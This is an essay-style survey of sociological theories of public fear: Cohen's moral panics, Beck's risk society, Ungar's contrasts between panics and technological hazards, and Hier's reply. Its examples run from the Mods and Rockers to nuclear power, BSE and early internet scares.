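# Moral panic or risk society: how to understand public concern about technological hazards, from nuclear power to AI

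## Two sociological accounts of public fear

Sociologists use two concepts, moral panic and risk society, to explain why large numbers of people come to fear the same thing. A moral panic is an episode in which a society sees some condition, person or group as a threat to its values and interests and reacts with exaggerated hostility. A risk society is one whose central conflicts concern dangers that its own industry and science produce. Stanley Cohen, a sociologist working in Britain, gave moral panic its standard definition in 1972. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published his account of the risk society in 1986, and it was translated into English in 1992.

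Cohen was writing about teenagers at the seaside and Beck about reactors and chemical plants, but people now use both vocabularies in arguments about technology, from nuclear power and genetically modified crops to artificial intelligence (AI). "Moral panic" in particular has spread beyond sociology, and its popular meaning is broader than the one sociologists use. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) describes calling a reaction merely a moral panic as a familiar way to dismiss whoever has raised the alarm in a public debate.

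### Moral panic

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) studied how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two youth styles with different dress and transport (Mods rode scooters, Rockers motorbikes). On a cold, wet Easter weekend in 1964, groups of bored young people in the small resort of Clacton scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. The police made 97 arrests and charged 24 people, only about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. Local authorities put the damage at £513. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading report, and the *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

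Cohen focused on how other people responded to the teenagers' fights rather than on why the teenagers fought. He worked from labelling theory, which holds that no act is deviant in itself and that groups create deviants by making rules and applying them to people. He adapted his sequence of events from research on disasters such as floods and tornadoes, reducing the researchers' seven phases of a typical disaster to four. In the warning phase, people notice signs of danger. The impact is the event itself. During the inventory, the people exposed take stock of what has happened, and in the reaction they organize rescue and remedy.

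After Clacton the newspapers compiled the inventory, and Cohen found that they distorted events in consistent ways. They exaggerated, making much of a boy who told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, which seemed to prove that the hooligans were rich. The boy had no bank account, yet Cohen heard the story again at a magistrates' conference four years later. Nearly every report also predicted that the trouble would recur, and when nothing happened in Hastings at Whitsun 1965, the *Daily Mirror* ran an item headed "Hastings – Without Them". Finally, the newspapers turned words and clothes into symbols, so that a fur-collared anorak was enough to mark its wearer as a delinquent.

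Cohen stressed one difference between moral panics and disasters. People's response to one hurricane does not bring on the next, but lurid coverage and heavy policing can draw more young people to the next bank holiday and teach them which side they belong to, so the reaction helps to cause the next impact. Criminologists call this loop deviance amplification. In his introduction to the book's third edition in 2002, Cohen wrote that the weakest link in the loop was the one from moral panics back to the behaviour of the people they target, because it rested on a crude psychology of contagion and suggestion.

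His general definition has lasted better. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, splits it into six steps:

1. A condition, episode, person or group emerges as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians man the moral barricades.
4. Accredited experts pronounce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
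6. The condition disappears, goes underground, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

A panic can stall or change course at any of these steps. Critcher also identifies four groups that drive it. The media matter most, because hardly anyone meets the supposed menace in person. Moral entrepreneurs are people or groups who campaign for some conduct to be condemned or suppressed. The control culture, a term Cohen took from the sociologist Edwin Lemert, consists of the police, courts and politicians who respond to a panic. In the Mods and Rockers case, their involvement spread from local forces to Scotland Yard, the Home Office and Parliament, and the Royal Air Force flew police reinforcements to the coast. Parliament strengthened a law on drugs and passed another on criminal damage, measures that Cohen considered as much ritual as remedy. The fourth group is the public, in whose name the others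 acted, though the people Cohen talked to could absorb the press's picture and still doubt it. The Mods and Rockers themselves became folk devils, his term for the people on whom a moral panic fixes blame.

Two other sociologists, Erich Goode in the United States and Nachman Ben-Yehuda in Israel, replaced the storyline with a list of five criteria, which Critcher sets out. In *Moral Panics*, first published in 1994, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) treat a moral panic as a scare about the supposed threat from a category of wrongdoers, in which the fear or hostility is out of proportion to the danger.

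- Concern: worry about a group's conduct rises, and polls, press coverage or lobbying register it. During the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, pollsters found widespread concern about child safety.
- Hostility: people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society. Local councillors in 1964 suggested hosing beatniks, who were neither Mods nor Rockers, off the beaches where they slept.
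- Consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and that the group is to blame. Garland remarks that society's guardians answered the seaside disturbances with one voice.
- Disproportionality: public concern exceeds what the objective harm warrants. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children went missing every year, a figure the press itself later attacked.
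- Volatility: the panic erupts and subsides quickly. Britain's first panic about "mugging" lasted thirteen months, in 1972 and 1973.

Hostility matters more than its place in the list suggests, because many exaggerated fears have no villain. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and a quarter of the population had received a vaccine before the government ended the programme as unnecessary. In the late 1990s many experts expected computers to fail at the turn of the millennium (the "Y2K problem"), but little went wrong. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite both as cases of excessive worry, and say that moral panics differ in having a folk devil. Y2K is a doubtful example, though. Programmers had spent years repairing the systems, so the small number of failures is poor evidence that the worry was groundless.

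Garland thinks the checklist omits the more important moral content of the reaction. In a real moral panic, people search their souls and treat the offence as a symptom of a wider sickness ("it's not only this"). His example is a series of fatal shootings of London teenagers in early 2007. Opposition politicians linked the deaths to absent fathers and a collapse of authority, and one also complained of binge drinking and a shortage of organ donors. But the prime minister, Tony Blair, insisted that the tragedy was no metaphor for British society. Police figures showed that gun crime was falling at the time, and Garland thinks people feared for a way of life.

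The standard criticism of the moral panic concept is that the word "panic" prejudges the reaction as irrational. Garland takes Cohen to be using the word in its dictionary sense, a sudden and excessive alarm that leads people into "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety". If excess is part of the meaning, anyone who applies the term assumes the reaction was excessive before investigating whether it was. Cohen conceded in 2002 that the word was unfortunate because it suggests a frenzied mob, but he still defended the analogy. He also denied that the label implies an imaginary problem, and the Mods he studied did break windows.

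Critics ask how anyone could measure a reaction and a threat on the same scale, and why the sociologist's reading should override the public's. Cohen answers that counting is sometimes enough. If about 200 people a year enter a country on false asylum claims, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion, whatever one's politics. This seems right where the false claims can be counted, but Cohen admits that questions of symbolism and moral gravity are harder to settle this way. So are questions about harms that have not yet happened. Counting past victims cannot show how much alarm a reactor design deserves if it has never failed. Garland also warns that scholars may attribute too much to panic and too little to rational reactions to underlying problems, and that the evidence often does not allow anyone to separate the two.

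### Risk society

Beck starts from the danger itself rather than, as Cohen does, from the reaction to it. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (Mythen, 2005) summarizes Beck's argument as a history in three periods. Before industry, people feared droughts and earthquakes and attributed them to gods, demons or nature. Industrial society added hazards such as workplace injuries and built institutions to contain them. Beck argues that since about the mid-1970s, western countries have lived with dangers that those institutions cannot contain. His usual examples are nuclear technology, chemical accidents and pollution. These dangers are side effects of progress in science and business, so a society produces more of them as it progresses.

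Beck distinguishes such dangers from older hazards, which "assault the nose and eyes". Nobody can see or smell radiation, so people learn that they are at risk only through instruments and specialists, which leaves them dependent on the professions that helped to create the danger. The harm also crosses borders. Droughts and earthquakes strike a particular place for a limited time, but no single government can keep out fallout or polluted air.

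An insurer needs to know the probability of a loss and have some limit on its size. Beck argues that insurance, like law and public welfare, took its present form in the nineteenth century and has little to offer against risks that nobody can calculate. Governments must still make decisions about such risks. When bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") spread through British herds, ministers had to tell the public whether beef was safe before scientists knew whether the disease could infect people. Beck compares this predicament to an obscene gamble, in which officials are held responsible for decisions they had to make without the relevant knowledge.

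The British sociologist Anthony Giddens makes much the same distinction in terms that are easier to apply elsewhere. External risks, such as floods and failed harvests, come from nature or the fixed conditions of life. Manufactured risks come from the growth of human knowledge and its effects on the world, and global warming is the obvious example. Actuaries can estimate the risk of a flood from the record of past floods. A new manufactured risk may have no such record, so experts disagree about its size and sometimes about whether it exists, and laypeople have to choose which experts to believe.

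Beck uses the phrase "organized irresponsibility" for arrangements in which many institutions help to cause a danger and none can be held accountable. Suppose thirty factories discharge into one river, each less than its permit allows, and children in a town downstream fall sick. The regulator set the limits on scientific advice, the scientists tested each chemical separately, and no plant's discharge would have done the damage alone. Everyone followed the rules, so a court would not find a culprit. Mythen describes the official response, as Beck sees it, as a mixture of denial, obfuscation and feigned assurances. People in this position have good reason to be angry but no obvious person to blame, which is nearly the reverse of a moral panic, where the press identifies a culprit from the start.

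Beck argues that political conflict in industrial society was over who gets goods such as wages, housing and health care, while in the risk society it is over who has to bear the "bads". He sums up the feelings behind these conflicts as "I am hungry!" and "I am afraid!". Hunger divides rich from poor, but he thinks contamination unites them because everyone has to breathe, hence his slogan "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also argues that the dangers wealthy countries export tend to come back to them, which he calls the boomerang effect.

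Critics of that slogan commonly object that Beck understates how unequally risks fall on rich and poor. Mythen, who collects the objections, argues that the affluent still buy their way out of danger and that risks seldom rebound on those who produce them. Alan Scott, one of the critics he cites, observes that smog is as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places are less smoggy than others. Mythen's most vivid example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where the poorest residents, mostly African American, had no transport to get out. The example fits poorly, because Beck's claim concerns manufactured hazards and he would count a hurricane as a natural one. Cohen cites a better example from research on "environmental justice", according to which social position helps determine who lives near nuclear waste.

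The criticism undermines Beck's claim that danger makes people equal, though it does not invalidate the category of manufactured risk. Beck reaches this claim, as Mythen complains, by treating the worst imaginable accident as representative of risk in general. Everyone would suffer alike in such an accident, but most pollution harms some people much more than others.

### Fear of technology

Fear of reactors or new software seems at first to fit Beck's account better than Cohen's. Cohen thought that anxieties about nuclear, chemical and biological hazards had partly replaced moral panics. He judged that the alarm over BSE was a panic but not a *moral* one, because people were arguing mainly about a technical question. He allowed that the distinction would collapse if the public came to see taking such risks as primarily a moral offence, and he noted that some writers believed this had already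 happened. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues more generally that technological hazards do not produce moral panics, while his opponents reply that societies moralize risks as readily as vice.

Classifying a public fear as a moral panic or as a response to manufactured risk may not settle whether it is justified. Goode and Ben-Yehuda consider methamphetamine harmful but still suspect that the American scare about it was a moral panic. Equally, a population could worry for decades about a manufactured risk that was small all along. The two questions are therefore which account describes what people are doing when they fear a technology, and whether anyone can infer from that label if the fear is justified.

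## Ungar's argument that technological hazards do not produce moral panics

Sociologists had built panic theory on scares about young people, drugs and street crime. In *Moral panic versus the risk society* (*British Journal of Sociology*, 2001), Ungar argued that public anxiety was moving to new nuclear, chemical, environmental, biological and medical dangers, and that fear of these dangers follows a different course from a moral panic. Other writers also separate risks from panics, but according to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), Ungar was the first to set out the differences systematically. The account below relies on Cavanagh's and Critcher's summaries of his position, of which Cavanagh's is the longer.

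Critcher takes Ungar to mean that the new anxieties are replacing old-style moral panics. That claim seems too strong. Critcher's article opens with British news from the summer of 2007, six years after Ungar's paper, and the stories are about the old subjects: a small girl assumed to have been abducted by a paedophile, a boy shot dead in a Liverpool pub car park, binge drinking, cannabis, migrant farm workers and dangerous dogs. Ungar could be wrong about replacement and still be right that fear of a nuclear reactor develops differently from fear of a mugger.

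### The contrasts

Moral panics, in Ungar's account, draw on a small stock of familiar moral threats, and the people who promote them use public anxiety to impose a moral order. People could see what was wrong with throwing stones on Clacton beach without a scientist's explanation. With a technological hazard, people fear a physical event that may never have happened before. *Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, a study of media coverage, similarly distinguishes threats to a society's values from irreversible catastrophes that technology or industry might cause. People therefore dispute whether a technological danger exists, how large it is and which groups it will reach, whereas in a moral panic they agree that the conduct is wrong.

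Blame in a moral panic settles early and stays where it is, whereas Ungar describes blame for technological hazards as following "roulette dynamics". People search for someone to hold responsible, and each candidate passes the blame along, until it falls on the routine practices of faceless corporate bodies rather than on any individual's misconduct. Suppose a toxic cloud escapes from a chemical plant. The company blames the contractor who serviced the valve. The contractor produces emails showing that the company refused to buy a new one. The company answers that the inspectorate had passed the old valve, and the inspectorate says that ministers had cut its staff. After two years, an inquiry concludes that the whole industry had been putting off maintenance. That conclusion may well be correct, but it does not identify anyone the public could hate as newspaper readers could hate a Rocker.

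Beck's idea of organized irresponsibility explains why the law cannot hold any one institution responsible for the harm. Ungar goes further and describes how public debate proceeds as a result.

Ungar also thinks that authorities direct moral panics from above, whereas fear of technology tends to come from the grassroots, through campaigns and social movements. *Policing the Crisis*, the 1978 study of the British mugging scare by Stuart Hall and his colleagues, explains how authorities do this. Reporters depend on the police, the courts and ministers for a steady supply of news, so these "primary definers" get to describe the problem first, and later coverage stays within their definition. In the case of nuclear power, which Ungar discusses, public hostility to the people who would have defined the problem in a crime scare weakened their power to direct the argument. The roulette helps to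 explain why, because a minister who denounces a reactor will soon have to explain who licensed it, a difficulty that does not arise when denouncing muggers.

This contrast is probably the weakest of the set, because it works only against the British version of panic theory. Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguish panics that an elite engineers from panics that begin with interest groups or at the grassroots, and they think elites matter least. In their view, the most effective panics combine popular feeling with agitation by people in the middle ranks of power. The American campaign over missing children, for example, owed a good deal to the parents of Adam Walsh, a boy whom a stranger abducted and murdered in Florida in 1981. Some alarms about biological hazards also come from the top, as the swine flu alarm of 1976 did. Knowing that a fear started from below is therefore not enough to tell whether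 it is a moral panic or an alarm about a hazard.

Experts have a settled role in a moral panic, where they diagnose the problem and propose solutions. In disputes over risk, Ungar says, their claims are contradictory and ambiguous, and nobody can resolve them. That last claim is too strong. The dispute over whether BSE could infect people shifted in 1996, when the British government announced a probable link to a fatal brain disease in humans, and the argument about Y2K ended on a date that everyone knew in advance. A safer claim is that such disputes often stay open for as long as governments have to make the decisions, which is also when the public is most afraid.

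One of two further contrasts Critcher mentions is that the older panics were local and the new anxieties are global. "Local" makes better sense as "within reach of one country's police, courts and parliament" than as "confined to one town", because the scares over mugging and missing children were national. Critcher suspects that a model designed for single nation-states may not cover terrorism, and the same would apply to fallout or to global warming, on which Ungar also worked. But not every technological hazard is global, since a leak from a chemical store may harm only the people who live beside it.

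The last contrast is that moral panics come with apparently viable remedies, while the new anxieties lack definitive solutions. The remedy for a panic only has to look as if it will work. *Moral Panic and Social Theory* (Rohloff and Wright, 2010) credits Goode and Ben-Yehuda with noticing that a panic often ends when the authorities pass a repressive and largely symbolic law, which shows that they have done something. A law against hooligans can satisfy the people who demanded it even if hooligans behave as before, but a symbolic law about radioactive waste leaves the waste where it was. Again there are exceptions, as a regulator can more or less end the matter by taking a contaminated food or a faulty device off the market.

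| | Moral panic | Technological hazard |
|---|---|---|
| What people fear | A threat to familiar moral rules | A physical catastrophe, often without precedent |
| Who raises the alarm | Authorities, from above | The public and social movements, from below |
| How blame moves | It fixes on a folk devil | It passes among institutions ("roulette dynamics") and ends with routine practice |
| What experts do | Pronounce on the problem and its solution | Disagree without resolution |
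| How far the danger spreads | Locally | Globally |
| Whether a remedy exists | Yes, or apparently so | No definitive one |

Few real cases will match one column in every row. The row on blame probably matters most, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda use the folk devil to distinguish moral panics from other exaggerated scares. If fear of a technology has no folk devil, it is not a moral panic by their definition, however excessive it is. Ungar's critics challenge him on this point, arguing that people moralize risks too and that one scare can contain both a folk devil and blame that shifts from target to target.

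### Whether duration is one of Ungar's criteria

The table leaves out a seventh contrast, that moral panics fade within months while fears of technology last for decades. Neither Cavanagh nor Critcher lists duration among Ungar's contrasts, so it looks like a later addition. The claim that panics are short-lived comes from panic theory itself, which includes volatility among its criteria.

The other half appears in Cavanagh, who presents it as her own argument. She thinks that panics about technology are more stable over time than other concerns because a technical problem calls for a technical answer, which then raises new problems. Her example is the software that parents and companies install to block pornography. It makes misuse easier to observe and so exposes harm that nobody had noticed, which seems to justify both the original worry and the purchase of the software. She adds that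 fears about the effects of new media go back to the printing press. This explains well why such fears return, but her evidence is better support for a string of scares about successive inventions than for forty years of worry about the same one.

Ungar's point about remedies is a better reason to expect concern about technological hazards to last. If a symbolic law often ends a panic, and no symbolic law can dispose of nuclear waste, then fear of the waste has no obvious end point. This inference goes beyond what Cavanagh and Critcher report, and it could be wrong, because people may get used to a danger or find something newer to worry about.

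Duration is also hard to observe. Rohloff and Wright complain that most studies of panics neglect the history that led up to the episode, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that panics leave traces that prepare people for later ones. A researcher who studied a single year of protest against reactors might see a sudden eruption, while one who studied forty years of fear of crime might see no sudden change. Some of the apparent difference in duration may therefore come from the length of time that researchers chose to examine.

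### Whether fear of a future harm can be out of proportion

Ungar's most ambitious claim concerns disproportionality. Panic theorists test for it by checking numbers, as Cohen does with asylum claims, by asking whether people ignore equally or more harmful activities, and by comparing trends, as when fear of crime rises while crime falls. Rohloff and Wright describe this last test as a historical measure.

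These methods all need a record of past harm, which a new technology may lack. Ungar concludes that the question of proportion does not arise for risks in the way that it does for moral panics. Cavanagh finds two separate reasons behind this conclusion. The first is that nobody can verify a claim about a disaster that has not happened. The second, more radical reason comes from Beck, who sees a risk as a state of transition between trust and disaster that exists only in and through public discussion. On that view, there is no independent fact against which anyone could call the discussion exaggerated.

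The radical reason is hard to accept. Whether a valve will crack in the next ten years depends on the metal, the pressure and the maintenance. Public discussion can reduce the risk by prompting someone to replace the valve, but the valve was no safer before anyone discussed it. The argument also fits poorly with the rest of Beck's theory. He accuses institutions of denying and obscuring dangers, and they can do that only if the dangers exist before the public hears of them.

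The argument from knowledge is more serious, but it doesn't establish Ungar's conclusion. Suppose that three competent teams estimate that a proposed chemical plant will cause 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths over its lifetime, and nobody knows which team is right. A campaigner who predicts a million deaths is still exaggerating, and an operator who promises none is still understating the danger. Even when experts disagree, their estimates usually form a range, and claims can fall outside it. A newspaper can also misreport a study, and a reader can establish that by checking the study, without waiting to see what harm the plant causes.

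These tests apply to people's claims, which are easier to check than their feelings. Some defenders of the moral panic concept have also begun to focus on claims. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* (2012) treats panics as rational and routine, and locates the disproportion in volatile bursts of claims-making that exaggerate real threats. This approach does not require showing that the public is irrational.

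The tests for exaggeration become weaker as the range of serious estimates widens. If estimates run from no deaths to several million, hardly any claim falls outside them, and a critic who says that the public is too frightened is in effect choosing the low end. The public's fear may still be exaggerated, since one of the estimates may be badly wrong, but the critic cannot show that it is.

Researchers can sometimes wait for the outcome of a scare and compare it with the initial fear. Hooker (2010), in *Health Scares*, analysed 158 publications on public health alarms, most of them by health professionals, covering 49 topics from oral contraceptives to anthrax. She compared the fears at the start of each event with what happened, using three broad grades (catastrophe, crisis and false alarm). Most of the events turned out to be false alarms. In several famous cases, including BSE, people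 had envisaged a catastrophe but the number of deaths was tiny. Many of the events involved the kind of biological and medical fear that Ungar had in mind, and Hooker could still make the comparison. It was crude, however, because none of the publications had quantified the fears and, in many cases, the scientists were still arguing.

Her finding is weaker evidence of excessive fear than it looks. She found many of the publications by searching for the word "scare", which people tend to use after a feared danger has caused little harm, though her list does include HIV/AIDS. She also compared outcomes with what experts feared, so the gap between them does not show that the public overreacted to what the experts had told it. And a low death toll may mean, as with Y2K, that the precautions worked, or that a real danger happened not to materialize.

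A single outcome can be misleading. Suppose a new infection has one chance in twenty of killing 100,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, so a government would be right to spend heavily on preventing it, but nineteen times out of twenty little will happen and the spending will look like hysteria. It would take a long series of such warnings to show whether "one in twenty" was a good estimate. If officials issued 200 independent warnings of this kind and about ten came true, their estimates were sound. If none came true, they were almost certainly exaggerating, because the chance that none of 200 accurate warnings would come true is less than one in 20,000. Health officials may eventually accumulate a series like this for outbreaks of disease, but nobody can do so for a technology that exists in one version and might fail only once.

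The older objection, that a reaction and a threat share no common scale, applies to moral panics as much as to risks. Cavanagh cites the criminologist Richard Sparks, who points out that anyone who calls a fear excessive is assuming a "hypothetically appropriate level of fear". Residents who knew the exact number of muggings in their city still could not work out from it how frightened to be. P.A.J. Waddington complained in 1986 that panic theorists of Hall's school never specified the appropriate level. Since the difficulty arises even where the police keep statistics, Ungar cannot use it to separate moral panics from fears about risks. The only part of the problem peculiar to new technology is the missing record of harm.

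Panic researchers also have trouble measuring the other side of the comparison, the amount of public concern, and here Ungar's criticism seems right. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports Ungar's complaint that researchers seldom have direct evidence of public involvement, such as vigilante groups, boycotts or protests. They rely instead on press coverage or new legislation, although journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the general public. Hier concedes that Ungar has described the pattern accurately but finds the critique suspect because it lacks a theory of how ideology and the media work. The doubts about press coverage that Cohen heard in his interviews support Ungar.

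Public fear is often easier to measure when it concerns a technology, because people who fear a reactor may march against it. Researchers can count the marchers, though they cannot count deaths that may never occur. For the seaside scare, they can look up the cost of the damage but have to guess how worried the public was.

Taken literally, Ungar's conclusion would also protect companies that describe a danger as negligible, which he presumably does not intend. If nobody can call the fear of a disputed future harm exaggerated, nobody can call that fear reasonable or show that such a company is wrong.

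Ungar could make his argument with a weaker premise. Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that if researchers cannot determine whether a fear is disproportionate, they cannot conclude that it is a case of moral panic. By the panic theorists' own rule, the label is unsupported when there is too little evidence about a hazard to show that the fear is excessive. This supports most of Ungar's argument, at least while the evidence remains limited. Once a technology has had decades of accidents and safe operation, researchers can put some figures on the harm and ask again whether the public was too afraid.

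## The reply that risks are moralized too

Ungar expected fears about risk to replace moral panics. The Canadian sociologist Sean Hier replied in 2003, in *Risk and panic in late modernity*, that more fear of risk should mean more panics. As Cavanagh summarizes the article, Hier argues that people mix calculation and shared values, rather than judging risks by the first and misconduct by the second, so taking a risk becomes a moral matter. A statistician could estimate the risk a father runs by driving with his toddler unbelted, but other parents also think worse of him for it. Hier regards this mixing as both a symptom and a cause of rising public anxiety.

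Ungar and Hier both think people worry a good deal about risk, but they disagree about whether that worry will focus on a person. In a book review, Ungar (1999) denied that reactions in a risk society focus on "relatively powerless folk devils", so Hier has to explain how a risk could come to have one.

### From personal caution to collective defence

Hier's explanation comes from research on moral regulation, the continuing effort to shape people's conduct through law, persuasion and self-discipline. Philip Corrigan and Derek Sayer developed the concept in a 1985 history of the English state. They argued that the state lasted by making one form of social order seem obvious to the people living under it. *Mapping New Research Directions in the Sociology of Moral Panic* (Smoczyński, 2016) reports that Alan Hunt found moral regulators on every political side. Religious fundamentalists campaigned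 for sexual austerity, radical feminists against pornography and harassment, and race activists for laws against hate speech. But panic researchers have mostly studied conservative outrage, as Cohen acknowledged.

Hunt also noticed that campaigners once condemned conduct simply as wrong, but increasingly cited the harm it did to the person or to society. If he is right, talk of risk may be the way modern people express moral disapproval, and part of Ungar's contrast between moral and physical threats would be a change of vocabulary. But many people who cite harm mean what they say. Someone who opposes smoking because it causes cancer would stop objecting if cigarettes became harmless, whereas someone who thinks it a vice would not.

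For years the two groups of researchers ignored each other. Hunt said so in a collection of essays that Hier (2011) edited. Students of moral regulation shared the common objection that the word "panic" prejudges the public. In 2002 Hier combined the two fields by describing a panic as a volatile, local outbreak of the long-running project of moral regulation. He developed the idea in *Thinking beyond moral panic* (2008), using the example of drink-driving. Rohloff and Wright set out his mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

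1. In ordinary times, public messages ask each person to drink responsibly. The drunk driver is a vague background figure whom nobody needs to name.
2. The advice depends on that figure. People limit their drinking so as not to become the drunk driver, and plan their journeys so as not to become the victim.
3. Someone ignores the advice, or seems to, and an identifiable person or group takes the place of the vague figure.
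4. The arrangement reverses. The harm now comes from someone in particular, and the group takes over the job of managing the risk, by coercion if necessary. Hier calls this moment a moral panic.
5. The alarm passes and the appeals to personal responsibility resume, until the next failure.

Panics are therefore routine in Hier's account, occurring from time to time in any society that relies on people to control themselves.

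The purpose of intervention also changes in the fourth step. Hier borrows the sociologist Mariana Valverde's contrast between Victorian charity and philanthropy. Charitable donors took little interest in how the poor spent the money, while philanthropists worked with poor people individually to improve their habits, and gained moral standing by doing so. Moral regulation resembles philanthropy in trying to reform character. In a panic, people only want to limit what the folk devil can do, either because he has not responded to the appeals or because they think him beyond reform. For example, a court that sends a drunk driver on an alcohol course is still trying to reform him, but people who want him banned from driving for life have given up on reforming him.

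Hier and his colleagues later applied the idea to the British panic of 2005 over "hoodies", young people whose hooded tops the public associated with crime. Britain was already debating laws on behaviour in public places, and they interpret the panic as a response to young people's apparent failure to behave prudently there. Smoczyński and Ian Fitzgerald extended the idea to the Polish workers who came to Britain after the European Union enlarged in 2004. Welfare states had treated unemployment as a problem for society to manage, but late-twentieth-century governments increasingly left individuals to protect themselves. Smoczyński and Fitzgerald argue that accusing Poles of stealing jobs offered an explanation to people who had failed to manage a risk that came from the economy. The case supports Hier's argument, because people blamed foreigners even though employers and ministers were obvious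 candidates.

The mechanism is weakest at its third step. People drive drunk every weekend, and newspapers seldom treat it as a national scandal. Hier answers that a panic begins when people think regulation is failing, but this explains nothing if the panic is the only evidence that they think so. A researcher would need separate evidence, such as rising arrests or a campaign that its sponsors admitted had not worked. The debate that preceded the alarm over hoodies is modest evidence of this kind.

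Drink-driving is a good example for Hier's purposes because car crashes are a hazard of technology. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (2017) discusses a classic study, Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981). Gusfield argued that researchers and policymakers had turned drink-driving into a "drama of individualism" about the "killer drunk", attributing crashes to the moral failings of motorists and paying less attention to social institutions and the physical environment. They could have asked, for example, why a town had pubs on its ring road but no late buses. Blame could have shifted among planners, brewers and car makers, as Ungar's account would suggest, but it settled on one type of person, the drunk driver.

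### Which risks the mechanism covers

Critcher (2009), in *Widening The Focus*, agrees that a moral panic is an extreme form of moral regulation, but objects that Hier's version risks "encompassing potentially any topic within its remit". People constantly urge one another to eat better, exercise more or save for old age. If the failure of any such appeal can start a panic, the theory does not explain why Britain had a panic over hooded tops but not over pensions.

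Critcher proposes sorting issues by how people talk about them. The three dimensions are how far people describe the issue as a threat to basic values (moral order), how far they think the authorities have a remedy (social control), and how far they expect individuals to solve the problem by becoming better people (self-regulation). Child sexual abuse, violent crime and asylum seeking rate highly on the first two, and Critcher considers them potential panics. Smoking, obesity and sexually transmitted disease rate highly only on self-regulation. People may nag smokers, but they seldom call them evil or try to expel them from society.

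Sexually transmitted disease fits awkwardly on that list, because Critcher's own survey of the field names AIDS among the main subjects to which researchers have applied the panic models. The category may be too broad. Or perhaps an issue's place in the scheme can change, since Critcher classifies how people talk about a problem, and that can change. Obesity, for example, would move towards panic if newspapers began to describe the parents of fat children as abusers. The scheme is therefore more useful for following one issue over time than for deciding permanently which issues can start a panic.

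According to Smoczyński, Hier replied in 2011 that researchers should keep panic and regulation apart as concepts, although the two "overlap empirically". This distinguishes a brief effort to restrain people from a lasting effort to reform them, but it does not settle which failures will set off a panic. Hier's account of folk devils is more helpful. Liberal societies let people do as they like so long as they do not harm others, and he says folk devils are the people whom others judge unable or unwilling to use their freedom in that way. By this criterion, a drunk driver is a likely folk devil, while a fat man who eats too much is an unlikely one because he mainly harms himself.

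The same criterion is a problem for Hier when he turns to the hazards that interested Ungar. People living near a reactor can't be exposed to its fallout responsibly or irresponsibly, so they have no imprudent neighbours to resent. The reactor also doesn't harm them through anyone's abuse of personal freedom, at least while its operators follow the rules. Nuclear power would probably score low on Critcher's self-regulation dimension, and on moral order too, unless people came to see running the risk as an offence in itself. Hier's mechanism therefore works best for technologies that ordinary people operate, and he would need another explanation for those they are only exposed to.

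*On Folk Devils, Moral Panics and New Wave Public Health* supports the first half of that conclusion. It draws on Beck's idea that knowledge lets people reduce their own risks, and infers that doing so becomes a way to display virtue, while anyone who does not becomes a "dangerous outsider". That plausibly describes how people regard a neighbour who ignores advice during an epidemic, but it would not apply to a chemical leak, which neighbours can do little about.

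Anyone who accepts Hier's account also cannot use the phrase "moral panic" to dismiss a fear of a technology, because in his sense the phrase describes how people are assigning blame, not whether the technology is safe. Rohloff and Wright note that he wants researchers to make no judgement about whether a reaction is right or wrong. For him, a claim about harm succeeds because it resonates with people's experience, whether or not anybody has measured the harm. Critcher would not give up such judgements, because he thinks assessing claims about harm is one of the main jobs of social science.

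### Cavanagh's test on the early internet

Hier's argument is mostly theoretical, but Cavanagh applied Ungar's contrasts to fears about the internet reported in the British press between 1995 and 2000. Newspapers warned that it would expose children to pornography and put them in contact with paedophiles. They also reported that it was addictive, would break up communities and marriages, and offered instructions for stealing cars and making bombs. Most of her evidence concerns pornography and child abuse.

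Cavanagh found both a folk devil and a roulette of blame in the same coverage. The folk devil was the paedophile lurking in a chatroom, but the press often treated other people as more culpable. In August 1996 the *Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, campaigned to "clean up the internet" and singled out two men in the industry. One was a director of a company that gave its customers access to illegal photographs, and the other ran a service that let suppliers of such pictures avoid detection. The *Telegraph* blamed governments, such as those of Holland and Sweden, for still allowing the material to circulate. Cavanagh thinks the two kinds of blame reinforced each other. Newspapers tended to portray the paedophile as sick rather than evil, a force of nature from which somebody should have protected the public, which raised the question of who had failed to do so.

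She finds the same pattern outside the internet. After the trial of the man who murdered two schoolgirls in the English town of Soham, public inquiries examined how he had been able to get a job as a school caretaker. The outrage moved from him to the police and their record-keeping, so the roulette can evidently start after a folk devil is in custody.

The *Observer*'s campaign is the more interesting case for technology. Ungar says the search for blame ends with faceless bodies. Internet companies were bodies of this sort, but the newspaper directed the blame at two people. Whether such people remain folk devils may depend on their resources. McRobbie and Thornton argued in 1995 that the spread of niche media allows folk devils to answer their accusers, and Hier found young people in the rave scene doing this through specialist television, music outlets and the internet. A company director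 with a press office and a lawyer can do it more easily. The roulette that Ungar attributes to technological risk may therefore arise partly because the accused are powerful.

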